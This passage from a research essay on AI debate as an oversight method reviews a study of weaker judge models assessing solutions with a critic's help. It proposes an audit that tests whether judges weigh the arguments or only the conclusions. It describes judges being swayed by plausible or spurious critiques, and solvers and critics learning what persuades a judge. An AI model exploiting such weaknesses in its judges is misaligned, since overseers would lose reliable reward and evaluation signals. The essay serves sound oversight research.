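*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what a judge does with an argument. In its debates, one model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the two can then reply to each other. A weaker judge from the same model family decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer explains its solution without a critic.

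This design followed a less successful one, in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026). When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. The researchers later explained that two debaters with separate solutions have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge scores each only on its own answer.

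The table shows the change in balanced accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions it rejects.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +13.1 |
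| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +2.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.7 |

The first five gains are statistically significant and the last three changes are not. The earlier formula for the strength of the training signal doubles any gain in balanced accuracy, so a gain of 14 points would raise the strength by about 0.28.

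Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since otherwise it has nothing to add. The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed how judges had reached their verdicts on code and logic problems. The judges that benefited from debate had checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of the cases they ruled on correctly. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge also checked less. These two judges mostly summarised what the critic had written. But in both pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so the comparison can't show which condition matters more.

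Even the better judges may be too trusting. On one measure of how often it ruled correctly, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking, unless judges often check a claim and still defer to the critic. The published rates cover only correct verdicts, so we can't tell from them how carefully judges checked when a critic misled them. The questions that critics got wrong were probably also harder, which may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

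Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the solution, its acceptance rate fell by 35 points for wrong programs and rose by 2 points for right ones. The Gemini judge's acceptance rate fell by 21 points for wrong logic solutions and rose by 12 points for right ones. Claude Opus was an exception because it accepted more of both, with increases of 33 points for right solutions and 9 points for wrong ones. Later replies made no clear difference to any of the judges that benefited.

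Some of the gain on code depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, which seems to have made the Qwen3.5-35B judge reject correct programs when it had no critic. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, and the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 7 on a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions. With the original prompt but a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage fell to 3 points. A critic therefore adds less as the judge gets better at assessing solutions alone.

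One reader objected that this isn't really debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a wrong answer. The researchers agreed that their setting is collaborative. Their results show that a judge can use advice from a critic who is trying to be right. In training, a critic rewarded for defeating the solver may give much worse advice, as the experiments with spurious critiques showed.

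### An audit with four cases

None of these debate experiments reports separately how judges treat good and bad arguments for right and wrong conclusions. Evans and colleagues' table comes close, and an overseer can run the same kind of test on any judge. The overseer needs a sample of answers with trusted labels for both the argument and the conclusion, with enough examples of all four combinations. The judge grades the arguments, and the overseer records how often it accepts them in each combination.

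Good arguments for wrong conclusions are the hardest to find, especially in mathematics and physics. The overseer can create examples in these fields by putting a false premise in the question. If a question gives the distance to the Moon as 600,000 km and asks how long light takes to get there, a correct calculation gives 2 seconds, although the true figure is about 1.3. The judge should accept the reasoning even if it identifies the answer as wrong.

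The table compares two invented judges with Evans and colleagues' 24 students. For the students, "right" means believable and "wrong" means unbelievable. The first four rows show the percentage of arguments accepted.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, right conclusion | 80 | 95 | 92 |
| Flawed argument, right conclusion | 30 | 85 | 92 |
| Good argument, wrong conclusion | 70 | 15 | 46 |
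| Flawed argument, wrong conclusion | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Effect of the argument | 50 | 10 | 19 |
| Effect of the conclusion | 10 | 80 | 65 |

The effect of the argument is the average difference between good and flawed arguments for the same type of conclusion. For Judge A, it is the average of 80 − 30 and 70 − 20, or 50 points. The effect of the conclusion is the average difference between right and wrong conclusions with the same type of argument. Judge A mostly responds to the argument, while Judge B and the students mostly respond to the conclusion.

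A single accuracy figure could hide how little a judge responds to the argument. Suppose both judges grade a set of solutions like the 237 that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, of which 130 were sound, 24 reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and 83 were wrong. Judge A would correctly separate sound solutions from the rest in 79% of cases, and Judge B in 87%. Judge B scores higher, even though it accepts 85% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, because the set contains few of them. An overseer who chose on overall accuracy would therefore pick Judge B.

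Which numbers matter most depends on whether the overseer has an answer key. An overseer with a key can already reject wrong conclusions, so it needs the judge only to separate sound from flawed arguments for correct conclusions. Judge A's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher for sound arguments than for flawed ones, but Judge B's is only 10 points higher, so using Judge B would add little to a reward based only on whether the conclusion is correct.

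Judge B can reject wrong conclusions only if it already knows which ones are wrong, so rejecting nearly all of them isn't enough to make it the better choice when there is no answer key. On problems it can't solve, it would favour whatever seems plausible. The audit should therefore include problems that are too hard for the judge and report those results separately. This matters for proof grading too, where models can be especially lenient on problems they can't solve.

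The sample also has to contain enough of the rarer cases. An acceptance rate of 50% is uncertain by about 20 points either way with 24 flawed positives, and by about 10 points with 100. If flawed positives are as common as in the physics sample, the overseer would have to label nearly 1,000 solutions to find 100 of them. The overseer could save work by inserting errors that don't affect the answer into sound solutions. Each altered solution can then be compared with an original of almost the same length and style. However, inserted errors have the same limitation as the bugs planted to train CriticGPT.

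If the scheme includes a critic, the overseer should repeat the audit with correct and spurious critiques attached. A judge that reads the argument should change its verdict when the critic names a real error and keep it when the critic invents one. The results can change during training as the solver and critic learn what persuades the judge, so the overseer needs to repeat the audit on recent answers.
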